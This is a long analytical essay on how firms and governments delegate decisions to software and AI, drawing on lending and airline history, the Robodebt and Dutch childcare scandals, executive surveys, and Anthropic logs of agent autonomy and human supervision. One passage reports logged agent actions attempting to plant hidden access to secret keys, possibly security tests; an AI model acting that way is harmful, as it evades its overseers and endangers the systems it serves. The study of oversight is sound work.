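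Banks could also use the same score as advice. In a 2005 study of small-business lending, Berger, Frame and Miller distinguished American banks that used the score to approve or reject loans automatically from those whose officers treated it as one input among several. Knowing only that a bank "used credit scoring" was therefore not enough to tell whether it had automated the decision.

Airlines delegated a decision that no person could have made at the necessary speed, which was whether to sell a cheap seat now or hold it for a business traveller who might book later. Kenneth Littlewood of the British airline BOAC published the basic rule in 1972. Refuse the discount booking if

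discount fare < full fare × the probability that full-fare demand will use up the remaining seats.

With fares of $150 and $400, the airline should refuse to sell a seat at the lower fare once the probability of selling it later at the higher fare passes 37.5%. After deregulation in 1978, American Airlines used such methods to match low-cost rivals' fares on seats it expected to fly empty, while protecting the rest for passengers who would pay more. Its fully automated system, DINAMO, began operating in 1988. The software set booking limits across the network, analysts reviewed the flights it flagged, and managers kept control of fares and routes. Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow, who worked for the airline's own technology arm, estimated the benefit at $1.4 billion over three years. An insider's estimate may be too high, but probably few strategic decisions at an airline are worth more than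 the rule for selling seats, even though each seat matters little.

Delegation went furthest and fastest in financial markets. In 1976 the New York Stock Exchange began electronically routing orders that people had written. Later, execution algorithms decided how to split a large order and when to send each piece, while a fund manager still chose what to buy. By about 2009, high-frequency trading firms, whose software also picks the trades, accounted for around half or more of American share trading. People still wrote the strategies, set the risk limits and could switch the system off.

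The weak point of automated trading was switching it off. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Its staff had formal authority to stop the trading at any time, but first they had to work out what was going wrong.

Gig work fits least well into an account of automating operational decisions, because the software took over management duties. Within a few years of Uber's launch in 2010, ride-hailing companies had automated much of a manager's ordinary work of assigning tasks, judging performance and dismissing the worst workers. Software assigned the rides and adjusted fares to bring drivers to busy areas, passengers rated the drivers, and a driver whose average fell too low could lose access to the app. In 2015 Min Kyung Lee and colleagues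 at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers and named the practice "algorithmic management". Companies also used it on employees. Documents that The Verge obtained in 2019 described an Amazon warehouse system that tracked productivity and generated warnings and dismissals automatically, though Amazon said supervisors could override it.

In part, delegation did climb from the operational to the managerial level. Managerial work passed to software early where a company could recast it as operational decisions. Companies cut the jobs of dispatchers and supervisors into millions of small decisions about one ride or one shift, each with a number attached. They left out whatever would not fit, such as noticing that a good driver's rating had dropped because of somebody else's broken card reader. People at head office still chose the rating threshold and the pay formula.

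### Systems built for executives

Automation could also have begun with advice to decision-makers in these decades. In the 1960s, computer departments promised executives a "management information system" that would give them immediate access to information about the whole firm. Haigh points out that the promise also served the departments' staff, who wanted executives to see them as more than clerical specialists and hoped to extend their influence as far as strategic planning.

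Gorry and Morton coined the term "decision support system" in 1971 for a tool that helps a person make a partly structured decision. A planner, for example, might change an assumption about sales and see what happened to production costs. The systems were designed to leave the decision to the person. Many became ordinary working tools, especially after spreadsheets arrived at the end of the 1970s, but their users were usually analysts and middle managers. Executives tended to see the results on paper, after someone else had chosen the assumptions.

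Executive information systems were meant to remove that intermediary. In 1982 John Rockart and Michael Treacy reported on about sixteen companies in which at least one of the three most senior officers regularly used a computer to get information, which was unusual enough to be news at the time. One celebrated success was the system at Lockheed-Georgia, an aircraft maker, which served about thirty top executives and forty operating managers by the mid-1980s. George Houdeshel and Hugh Watson reported in 1987 that its average user looked at five or six screens a day. Typical use at less successful systems was probably lower, though nobody seems to have measured it well across firms.

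Those screens mostly showed status information, such as orders, cash and the progress of a contract. A system of this kind could influence a strategic decision by leaving information out, but it didn't recommend whether to bid for the next aircraft. It also competed with executives' habit of getting information by talking to people. Henry Mintzberg observed five chief executives for a week each, in research he published in 1973, and found that they spent 78% of their time in conversation. Much of what they wanted to know was gossip or people's intentions and moods, which no database contained.

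By the 1980s, even some chief executives had a computer on their desk, which they used to get information. The advice-first path requires executives to defer to computers, but there is little sign that they did.

### From caseworkers to system designers

Governments went through the same change as lenders, although citizens cannot switch to another provider. In 2002 the Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described it in three stages. In a "street-level" bureaucracy, officials judge cases in person and have considerable discretion. In a "screen-level" bureaucracy, they enter answers into a program that guides them towards a decision. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, software makes the decision, and the remaining staff design or manage the software or answer questions from the public.

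Bovens and Zouridis used Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples. Officials had once handled both and could take circumstances into account. By the time of the study, computers calculated the grants, and a speeding case could go from roadside camera to demand for payment with hardly any human involvement. Bovens and Zouridis argued that the discretion had moved to the legal staff and system designers who turn a statute into code and must decide in advance what counts as income or as living away from home. Few of these people ever meet applicants, and parliaments do not vote on the code.

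From 2016, Australia's welfare agencies ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where the two did not match and the recipient could not explain the difference, the system spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The system would treat her as having earned A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she truthfully reported nothing, and demand money back. Langlois's railway companies had levelled the ground to suit their locomotives, but Robodebt assumed that people already earned the same amount every fortnight.

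Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year. The new system at one point sent about 20,000 letters a week, because it skipped most of the investigation and left recipients to prove their innocence, sometimes with payslips several years old. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected roughly A$750 million of it. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not match the legislation.

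The calculation was simple arithmetic and involved no sophisticated AI. An ordinary caseworker who phoned an employer would have caught the problem in the student's case within minutes, and caseworkers had made roughly that kind of check for years.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a model selected claims for review and officials decided them. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score benefit claims for risk, and one of the indicators was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. The riskiest claims went to officials, who were not told why the model had picked them, according to a 2021 Amnesty International report. The officials applied an all-or-nothing reading of the law, under which a parent who failed to document a small part of her own contribution might have to repay the entire year's benefit. Repayments often totalled tens of thousands of euros.

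Early estimates put the number of wrongly accused parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognized more than 35,000 victims. A parliamentary committee published a damning report in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month. An official formally made each decision, but the model flagged parents as suspicious, and the official could not examine the basis for the flag. The all-or-nothing rule, which people had adopted and courts upheld until 2019, caused the financial ruin. With a milder rule, the model would still have discriminated, but far fewer families would have lost their homes or savings over a missing receipt.

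### Many small judgments become one large one

In each of these cases, a rule replaced thousands of separate judgments, and whoever wrote the rule gained the influence that the loan officers, booking clerks and caseworkers lost. For example, the lender can decide in one meeting to lower its cut-off from 10% to 8%, and it will then refuse every applicant in between.

Moving a rule from caseworkers into software changes the risk even when it does not change the average number of mistakes. In an invented agency, 1,000 caseworkers each handle 400 cases, and each has a 2% chance of misunderstanding a particular rule. About twenty of them will get it wrong, affecting some 8,000 people, and colleagues who apply the rule differently may well notice. If one design team with the same 2% chance of error writes the rule into software instead, the expected number of people affected is still 8,000. But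 there is a 98% chance that nobody is affected and a 2% chance that all 400,000 are, with no colleagues applying the rule differently who might notice the error. Good testing makes the second outcome less likely, but Robodebt suggests that testing helps only if somebody is willing to act on bad results.

Zannetos and Sertel (1970), in *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures*, proposed assessing decentralization by how much judgment a unit has left once its objectives are fixed. They were replying to the view, held by Myers (1965) in *The Impact of EDP on Management Organization and Managerial Work* (EDP stands for electronic data processing), that computerized control centralizes a firm because higher management decides how the control system works. By this reasoning, they argued, no organization could ever be decentralized, since the decision to decentralize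 also comes from the top. Their argument also answers the possible objection that nothing has really moved because senior people have always set the rules.

That is the better test, and it supports the claim about discretion. The lending handbook of 1950 also came from head office, but it let the loan officer decide whether an applicant seemed reliable, while an automatic cut-off leaves her nothing to decide. The test also shows that "higher up" is only roughly right, because the people who gained discretion were often programmers, statisticians and policy lawyers without high rank, or an outside supplier. If a board formally approves a lending policy whose details only two analysts understand, those analysts hold much of the real authority.

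The evidence for a bottom-up path is therefore mixed. Delegation began with operational decisions and reached parts of managerial work, but after sixty years of automated lending, no major bank had let software choose which markets to enter. Delegation spread mostly to other decisions at the same level that were numerous and had measurable results. Each delegated operation also required people to make design choices, which were larger than the decisions being automated.

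### Machines that could not give open-ended advice

How far this history applies to current AI depends on what the older systems lacked. A credit score covers one question about one kind of applicant. A decision support system could explore a production plan because specialists had spent months building a model of that plant, but it was useless to an executive worried about a rival's new product. None of these systems could read board papers and produce arguments against the proposal in them. Executives had so little machine advice before 2020 that their failure to defer to it is weak evidence against the advice-first path.

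Mintzberg found that executives preferred talking to reading, which gave them good reason to ignore information systems they had to read on a screen. A chatbot can hold a conversation, so the same preference now favors using it. Executives also don't need a specialist to build a model before each question.

The sideways spread of delegation may also be a poor guide to what AI will take over. Older software could not decide anything until somebody wrote a rule or assembled thousands of past cases with known outcomes. It was therefore not used for unfamiliar operational problems, such as the plant supervisor's strange vibration, or for most managerial work that nobody had divided into small tasks. An AI agent can attempt such cases from a general instruction. If it does, a later royal commission may find no cut-off or averaging formula to examine, and the company that trained the model will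 hold part of the discretion that once moved to the organization's own designers.

Some of the older findings depend on who controlled the technology rather than on what it could do. City governments with similar computers got opposite results for this reason. AI does not remove a middle manager's interest in a larger department or a chief executive's interest in a smaller one.

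## What executives and workers report

Executives now get plenty of advice from AI, and consultancies, software companies and trade publications often ask them what they do with it. Some also ask how much companies let AI decide without anyone's approval. Surveys give the quickest and broadest view of both uses of AI, but they record only what people say, and the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

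### Advice at the top

*Inside the C-Suite* (2026), from the Capgemini Research Institute, has the most detailed figures on how top executives use AI. The institute, part of the French consulting and technology company Capgemini, surveyed 500 top executives, including 100 chief executives, in August and September 2025. All worked at organizations with annual revenue above $10 billion. The institute asked whether they used AI tools "to support or inform strategic, C-level decision-making". It defined such decisions as major choices like entering a market or buying a company, so the retailer's move into Portugal would count.

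Only 17% used AI actively, meaning as standard practice at several stages of a decision. Another 42% used it in isolated decisions, 31% were experimenting, and 9% were interested but unsure what to do with it. 38% expected to be active users within one to three years.

Active use was 26% among technology executives, 17% among chief executives and 10% among other executives, such as heads of finance and operations. For these figures to average 17%, technology executives must have made up about a third of the sample. Without them, active use falls to about 12%. The definition of AI was also broad enough to include machine-learning dashboards that predict quarterly earnings, so some respondents may have been thinking of forecasting software that their finance departments bought years ago.

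Capgemini also asked executives what main role AI played in their decisions. For 70% it was helping with emails, documents, research and analysis, and for 29% it was extending or challenging their strategic thinking. Within three years, 78% expected the strategic role to be the main one. Only 1% expected AI's main role to be making decisions without human supervision, and about 6% expected it to be making them under supervision.

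The question asked for AI's main role, so it doesn't support Capgemini's reading of the 1% as the share who think AI could make certain strategic decisions by itself. An executive who expected AI to advise her on forty decisions and settle two small acquisitions unaided would have picked an advisory role. The share who expect AI to make some strategic decisions by itself could be well above 1%.

The executives also said how they tend to respond when AI contradicts their judgment:

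- 39% explain their reasoning to the AI, ask for the basis of its recommendation and work towards a better decision with it.
- 27% discuss the recommendation with their team.
- 17% have the AI rerun the analysis or produce a new recommendation.
- 16% override it.
- 1% follow it.

The answers describe how executives first respond to a disagreement with AI, but not whose view prevails, so they are weaker evidence against deference than they first appear. Capgemini counts 56% of executives as collaborating with AI, combining the 39% who reason with it and the 17% who have it try again. If those executives eventually accepted the AI's view half the time, it would prevail in at least 29% of disagreements, even though almost nobody reports following it.

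The question also does not capture any influence AI has before an executive forms a view. Capgemini encourages leadership teams to use AI to help define what to discuss and why, and it describes a head of strategy at a car company who had AI frame the strategic questions and design the agenda for a planning session. This is the informal route to real authority that Park described, and an executive influenced this way may never find that AI contradicts her. Capgemini did ask for views on a statement that AI would soon handle most top-level decision-making while people chose from the options it proposed. This is close to the advice-first path, but Capgemini used the answers to help rank which executive jobs would change most and did not report how many respondents agreed.

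A survey by Charter, a workplace research and media company, suggests the opposite about deference to AI. In August 2026, Charter polled 5,002 US office workers who used AI at work and whose employers had at least 100 staff. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of the 503 executives, 34.8% of the 1,547 managers and 16.3% of the 2,952 individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) trusted AI more than their own judgment.

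If these were random samples, chance could easily explain the two-point difference between executives and managers, but not the gap of at least sixteen points between those two groups and individual contributors. Trust in AI therefore rises from individual contributors to managers and then levels off. In Capgemini's sample, chief executives and heads of finance and operations trusted AI less than other top executives did.

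Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, told Peck that executives are under pressure to produce answers quickly. He also said that AI is better at writing an executive summary than at solving the specific problem an individual contributor faces that day. If he is right, executives and workers are partly rating AI on different tasks. An executive may be thinking of a market overview that she can't easily check, while an engineer may be thinking of code that failed when she ran it.

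The gap between Capgemini's 1% and Charter's 32.8% probably has several causes. The surveys were about a year apart, and AI improved a lot in that time. Charter counted vice-presidents and the owners of much smaller companies as executives. Trusting AI in general is also easier to admit than obeying it in a dispute. Peck points out that Charter did not measure whether executives follow AI's advice on consequential decisions.

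For *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026), the IBM Institute for Business Value and the forecasting firm Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 chief executives and equivalent leaders in 33 countries and regions between February and April 2026. Of these leaders, 64% were comfortable making major strategic decisions based on AI-generated input, which could mean a sales forecast or a full recommendation to buy a competitor. IBM calls the figure a significant shift in mindset since 2025, when 62% said generative AI was too risky for core business functions. But these were different questions, and a chief executive could easily keep a chatbot away from payroll while reading its analysis of a rival.

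### Decisions that no person approves

The same chief executives estimated that AI made 25% of their organizations' operational decisions without human intervention, and they expected that share to reach 48% by 2030. IBM says these decisions often include updating prices, allocating stock, rerouting shipments and fixing IT incidents.

The meaning of "25% of operational decisions" is unclear. Suppose the retailer's clerks decide 200,000 refunds a year, its managers draw up 2,400 staffing plans, and its software places five million stock orders. Software then makes 96% of the individual decisions but handles only a third of the kinds of decision. A chief executive could defend either answer, or say zero if she doesn't regard a reordering formula as AI. The research firm Gartner forecast that AI agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, according to CFO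 Dive. Either companies passed that level two years early, or Gartner and the chief executives were counting different things.

The 48% forecast is probably too high as well. In 2024, nearly half of the chief executives in IBM's survey expected advanced AI to be mainly driving growth by 2026. In 2026, only 10% said that it was. The comparison is a little unfair, because IBM meant generative AI in the earlier survey and AI agents in the later one, but it suggests that these respondents expect change to come faster than it does.

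The best evidence on which decisions companies delegate comes from the first *Trust in Agentic AI* survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026), released on 3 December 2026. EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior business and government leaders. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 83% used AI agents for lower-risk internal work and 60% for tasks involving customers. Agents could make or approve "material business decisions" at 41% of organizations, initiate financial transactions at 21%, and sign and carry out contracts at 19%.

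These figures fall as the stakes rise, as expected on the bottom-up path, but the 41% is puzzling because at least 20% of organizations let agents make or approve material decisions but not start a payment. Perhaps their agents approve loans or change prices while other systems move the money. Respondents may also have taken "material" to mean anything that matters to the business. An accountant would reserve the word for something large enough to affect an investor's view of the company, but EY's respondents came from all kinds of management.

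A survey by Grant Thornton, another accounting firm, shows how much the wording matters. It found that 95% of organizations do not let agents make "fully autonomous, high-stakes decisions without human review". That leaves about 5%, compared with EY's 41%. Both surveys may be accurate. An agent that approves a $50,000 order that a manager can cancel the next day arguably makes a material decision, but not a fully autonomous, high-stakes one.

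Only 6% of EY's respondents could monitor, detect and recover from problems across most or all of their agents, so at least 35% of organizations had given agents material decisions without that ability. Most (65%) could stop an agent or revoke its access immediately. In the previous year, 99% had at least one agent problem or near miss. EY did not ask how serious these were, so they could range from a misdirected email to a lost contract.

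Leaders with full coverage were more willing to delegate, with 54% saying they would let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of other leaders. For regulatory filings, the figures were 46% and 24%. This fits the idea that companies delegate what they can detect and undo. But the causation may run the other way, since a company that has already decided to let agents make payments has more reason to buy controls. The 6% also amounts to only about 105 organizations.

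Delegation can also reverse. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asks companies whether they let AI agents put code or system changes into live use when automated tests are the only check. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organizations with autonomous agents said they already allowed this for certain changes or were building towards it within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that this figure fell to 56% in August, while the share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

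The 56% includes 32% who already allowed such changes in August, though only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% who were still building the capability. The 32% works out at about 38 people in a sample of 140.

Companies may not have changed their minds so quickly. The two samples were made up of different VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and more of the August respondents had the final say on buying AI. Plumb notes that the figure also fell among those buyers alone, from 88% to 61%. But reported use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools nearly doubled in the same month, from 31% to 59%. Companies seldom adopt software that fast, so the two groups probably also differed in other ways.

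Companies have a plausible reason for caution. In the August survey, 61% of respondents who tested AI before release said they had seen, within the previous year, an agent or AI feature pass its tests and then cause a failure that reached customers.

### One New Zealand's drifting campaigns

MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR) interviewed 27 executives at nine global companies in 2025 and 2026. Its paper *Designing Decision Rights for AI* draws on these interviews to develop a matrix that classifies decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is low when the data clearly determine the answer. Risk depends on how much damage a wrong decision does and how hard it is to reverse. The main example is One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that was using more than fifty AI agents in early 2026.

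| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Example at One New Zealand | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Selecting customers for a marketing campaign | An agent builds the list, and marketers review it before launch. |
| Consequential | Low | High | Upgrading a customer's plan | Agents act within set limits, and people handle exceptions. |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Producing campaign ideas and content | Agents draft, and marketers choose what to use. |
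| Strategic | High | High | Balancing demand and capacity in the network | An agent recommends how to manage power use, and people decide. |

"Strategic" here doesn't mean what Anthony meant by it. Balancing a network's load is part of running the business and doesn't change its goals, so in Anthony's scheme it is an operational or managerial decision. We can therefore learn little from the matrix about boardroom decisions. It is more useful for distinguishing the prediction that AI takes over operational decisions first from the prediction that it takes over routine ones first.

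One New Zealand lets agents make some decisions where a mistake would be costly, provided the right answer is clear. Its leaders ruled that an agent must never give a customer a wrong price, and they use that rule to decide which customer requests agents may handle alone. Agents now resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in the company's app. People still make decisions about the network, where reliability has to be weighed against cost, even though these decisions concern day-to-day operations.

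Decisions can move from one cell of the matrix to another. The marketing teams first used agents to create content, while people set the goals and chose what to publish. They are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish and adjust in response to customer behavior. MIT CISR classes this as a shift from exploratory to strategic decisions and says it raises new questions about governance and accountability.

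The risk rises because the marketer no longer reviews each draft before it reaches customers. She can throw away a bad slogan, but a live campaign that rewrites its own offers might promise the wrong price to thousands of people before she sees it. Each step towards that point extends something the agents already do, so the teams could reach high-risk delegation without ever considering it as a single decision. One New Zealand has also gradually added more "closed-loop" automation to its network agents, which lets them act on their own readings without waiting for a person. In both cases, AI moves from giving advice to making decisions within one department, but does not take over decisions from higher levels of the organization.

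One company is weak evidence for a general rule, and this one approved some of the material about itself. The interviewees were mostly executives responsible for technology, AI or strategy, and the briefing describes no agent that failed. The company's safeguards seem sensible as described. Every agent has a named business owner who is responsible for its results, and the company introduces agents to small groups of customers before using them widely.

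### What the sponsors sell and what the respondents can see

Most of the organizations behind this evidence have something to sell, and they can usually get favorable results without falsifying anything because they choose the questions and the headline. In July 2025, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders for Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells automation software. Only 6% of companies fully trusted AI agents to run their core business processes (Fortune, 2025). "Fully" is a high bar, since few managers would say they fully trust their own staff to do that. A low figure helps companies that sell ways of making agents more dependable.

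| Source | Who answered | What the organizer or sponsors sell | Term open to interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capgemini Research Institute | 500 top executives | AI consulting and systems | "support or inform" |
| IBM Institute for Business Value | 2,000 chief executives | AI software and consulting | "operational decisions" |
| EconoTimes, on EY's survey | 1,754 senior leaders | Auditing and consulting, including on AI controls | "material" |
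| Peck, on Charter's survey | 5,002 office workers who use AI | Workplace research and media | "trust" |
| Plumb, on VentureBeat's survey | 140 readers and panel members in August | Technology news and research | "certain production changes" |
| Fortune, on the Harvard Business Review survey | 603 business and technology leaders | Automation software and cloud computing | "fully trust" |

Commercial interest can favor both high and low figures in the same survey. A client could infer from the 41% in EY's release that competitors are already delegating important decisions, and from the 6% that nearly everyone needs help with controls. EY also reports that 64% of leaders with full controls named savings of time or cost on tasks as a leading benefit, against 39% of the rest. These findings may all be true, but EY advises on AI controls and had a commercial reason to publicize them.

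The loose terms in the table cause different problems. Each respondent can set her own threshold for "material". "Support or inform" covers everything from summarizing the board papers to writing a recommendation that the board adopts word for word. Surveys also often don't specify what the AI may act on. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports that more than half of 3,600 decision-makers say their AI can act on its own, but this could describe AI that only filters spam.

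Executives may also misreport their own use of AI, though it is unclear whether they overstate or understate it overall. Some have reason to overstate it because they want to look modern, while others hide it. Capgemini Research Institute cites a study by the software company SAP in which 54% of top executives admitted concealing their AI habits. Among the executives in Capgemini's own survey who preferred not to discuss AI's role publicly, 72% feared damage to their reputation if a decision influenced by AI went wrong. Executives who rely on AI most may have the most to conceal, in which case surveys would understate how much they defer to it.

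Another problem with answers about delegation is that senior people describe work they don't do. The chief executives in IBM's survey led organizations with a median revenue of $5.8 billion, and probably few of them had watched an agent reroute a shipment. EY (2026) reported in its March 2026 Technology Pulse Poll that 52% of department-level AI initiatives at technology companies ran without formal approval or oversight. Leaders are less likely to know what agents decide in initiatives they haven't approved.

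In VentureBeat's July and August data, people with the final say on buying AI were more likely than other respondents to report or plan unreviewed changes. In July, 88% of these buyers did so, which implies about 65% for everyone else, given the buyers' share of the sample. In August, the figures were 61% for the buyers and about 50% for the rest. The two groups worked at different companies, so the gap doesn't prove that buyers exaggerate.

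A more reliable survey would ask about particular decisions. A clerk can say who approved the last refund she dealt with, whether anyone read the case, and who could have stopped the payment. A director can say who drew up the options for the last acquisition and whether the board added any of its own. None of the published results break the answers down this way.

### Delegation at the bottom, advice at the top

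The surveys are better evidence of what companies delegate first than of how much they delegate. If respondents exaggerate everything to a similar degree, the percentages are too high but the ranking is still correct. EY's respondents delegate lower-risk internal work most often and contracts least often. VentureBeat's companies allow unreviewed changes only in low-risk cases, and Fortune reports that trust in agents is largely confined to lower-risk work. This agreement is more convincing because the organizations have different products and asked different questions.

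The ranking, however, describes a single point in time. It would look the same if companies started with internal work and gradually moved on to contracts, or if they settled early on what agents may do and never went further. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require surveying the same companies over several years. The only repeated measure of delegation here, VentureBeat's, spans one month and draws on different respondents, and it fell over that period.

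AI advice had clearly reached the top of organizations by September 2025, when 59% of the executives Capgemini surveyed used AI for at least some strategic decisions. Capgemini surveyed only executives, and Charter surveyed only people who already used AI, so neither can show whether leaders began taking AI's advice before their staff did. Delegation to AI at the bottom of organizations seems to have started at about the same time as advice at the top. Companies that have put AI observers on their boards have so far mostly let them advise but not vote.

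Executives expect both trends to continue at the same levels of the organization. IBM's respondents expect AI to make nearly twice the share of operational decisions by 2030, and Capgemini's expect it mainly to sharpen their own thinking. Very few expect its main role at the top to be making decisions alone. Executives may be wrong, as they were about growth, and people are not neutral judges of whether a machine will take over their own jobs. For now, their answers give little support to the bottom-up path's claim that delegation will extend to strategic decisions. The other path's claim about deference is still open, since between 1% and a third of executives might qualify, depending on the question asked.

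The surveys provide the least information about managerial decisions. Their questions covered strategy for executives, operations for chief executives and software changes for technology buyers, but none covered whether AI had drafted a regional manager's staffing plan for the next month, for example, or whether the manager had changed it. EY's "material" category may include some of these decisions, but they can't be separated out. The managers in Charter's survey were at least as willing as the executives to trust AI over their own judgment, and managers make far more decisions in a year.

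## What records of AI in use show

Software logs can record whether a person approved an agent's action beforehand and how long the agent worked before anyone stepped in. Executives answering a survey can only estimate these things. Researchers have no such logs for decisions at the top of organizations, only announcements from a few companies and one government that an AI system has joined a board, committee or cabinet.

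### How long agents work alone

The most detailed logs come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, uses two kinds of data. The first is sessions in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which the researchers could follow from start to finish. The second is a sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message. These came from agents that other organizations had built through Claude's API, which lets software use the model directly. The tool calls cover more industries, but the researchers saw each one in isolation. They could not read the underlying data for privacy reasons, so Claude classified it.

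A turn in Claude Code runs from the moment the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase therefore describes a small number of ambitious uses. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, when the number of users was doubling and people were returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Duration is also only a rough measure of how much work people hand over, because a faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn.

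The rise was smooth, but if better models alone had caused it, it should have jumped at each release. Anthropic infers that people were letting the agent do less than it could, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". This fits Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a choice separate from capability.

Users also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. By default, Claude Code asks permission for each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, on about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

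### Why approval and interruption rise together

Suppose a programmer asks for a change that takes thirty actions, and the twentieth is a mistake. If she approves every step, she refuses the twentieth and the log records no interruption. If she lets the agent run and watches, she has to stop it, and the log records an interruption. She catches the mistake either way, but approving each step takes twenty decisions and watching takes one. In the terms used for the refund desk, switching from approving to watching is a move from advice to a default with a veto.

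How much control users keep when they approve actions automatically depends on whether they watch the session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical Claude Code session has about four turns. If interruptions fall at random, an experienced user would interrupt about 31% of such sessions and a new user about 19%. These averages do not show whether the users who approve everything are the ones who interrupt. All the interruptions could come from other sessions, with nobody watching the automatically approved ones. People who reach 750 sessions also differ from those who gave up after twenty, so growing trust may explain only part of the change with experience.

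Programming suits this kind of supervision because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, which could slow the same shift in those fields.

Later figures from inside the company suggest that supervising agents gets harder as their number grows. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. An employee who only supervised would have ten minutes for each hour of agent work. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents waiting for human input caused 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at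 the company.

A firm in this position can speed up by requiring fewer approvals. It might then gradually move to full delegation because its people are busy, even though no one has shown that the agents need less checking. Anthropic builds and sells the agents, so its staff probably use them far more than staff at most companies do. If other firms start using agents as heavily, they will face the same shortage of attention with less expertise in the technology.

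### What the agents were doing

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in the February study. Customer service, sales, finance and other business uses each accounted for a few percent at most. The gap is partly due to the counting method, since an agent may edit the same file dozens of times to finish one programming job. The gap could be smaller if completed jobs were counted.

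Claude rated the actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how much the agent seemed to act without explicit human instructions. These are some of the groups with ratings near the extremes.

| What the agents did | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Sent meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Traded cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Released bug fixes to live websites | 3.6 | 4.8 |
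| Retrieved patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Moved reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |

In this table, agents had the most autonomy in the two least risky activities, trading and reminders, and the least in the two riskiest, as the bottom-up path predicts. There were exceptions, such as attempts to plant hidden access to secret keys, which scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, though Anthropic believes many of the riskiest groups were security tests. Anthropic also could not tell whether the trades moved real money.

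About 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions in the sample, appeared irreversible. The 73% figure could be too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, or too low, because a customer's staff may have reviewed results after they left Anthropic's systems.

People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. This pattern fits poorly with the idea that organizations delegate simple work first and supervise hard work more closely. The stakes of a task seem to limit delegation more than its difficulty does.

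### Planning and execution

The later study examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 programming sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). Users made about 70% of the planning decisions and only 20% of the execution decisions.

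People who knew more about the task handed over more work. An expert's instruction led the AI to take about twelve actions, compared with five for a novice's. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss loses real authority when she is poorly informed. These experts look like the opposite case, because they can specify what they want and recognize a wrong result, so they can delegate much of the execution and still control the outcome. Novices are less able to judge the work, even though they hand over less of it.

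The 70% figure may overstate how much of the planning users control. When Claude stopped on its own in the February study, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches it had proposed (35% of these stops). Requests for approval accounted for 11%. A user who picks one of the proposed approaches makes a planning decision, but Claude has chosen the options. Neither study reports how often users rejected all the options and supplied their own.

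### Automated and advisory use

Anthropic also publishes an Economic Index, a series of reports that sorts conversations into "automation" and "augmentation". In automation, a person hands Claude a task and gives little further input, or only sends the result back for changes. In augmentation, the person learns something, works through a task with Claude or gets feedback on their own work. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of business uses through the API as automated, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai, its chat service.

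Since then, use has not moved steadily towards automation. PPC Land reports that augmentation on Claude.ai rose from 52% in November 2025 to 53% in February 2026, while automation fell sharply in the API data. It attributes the fall to a change in how workflows were classified, so the fall is weak evidence of what businesses did.

Automated use does not always mean that a decision was delegated, either. "Translate this document" counts as automated use even if a lawyer treats the translation only as advice and checks every line before her client signs anything. The API figure will include both drafts that wait for someone's review and refunds that go straight to the customer.

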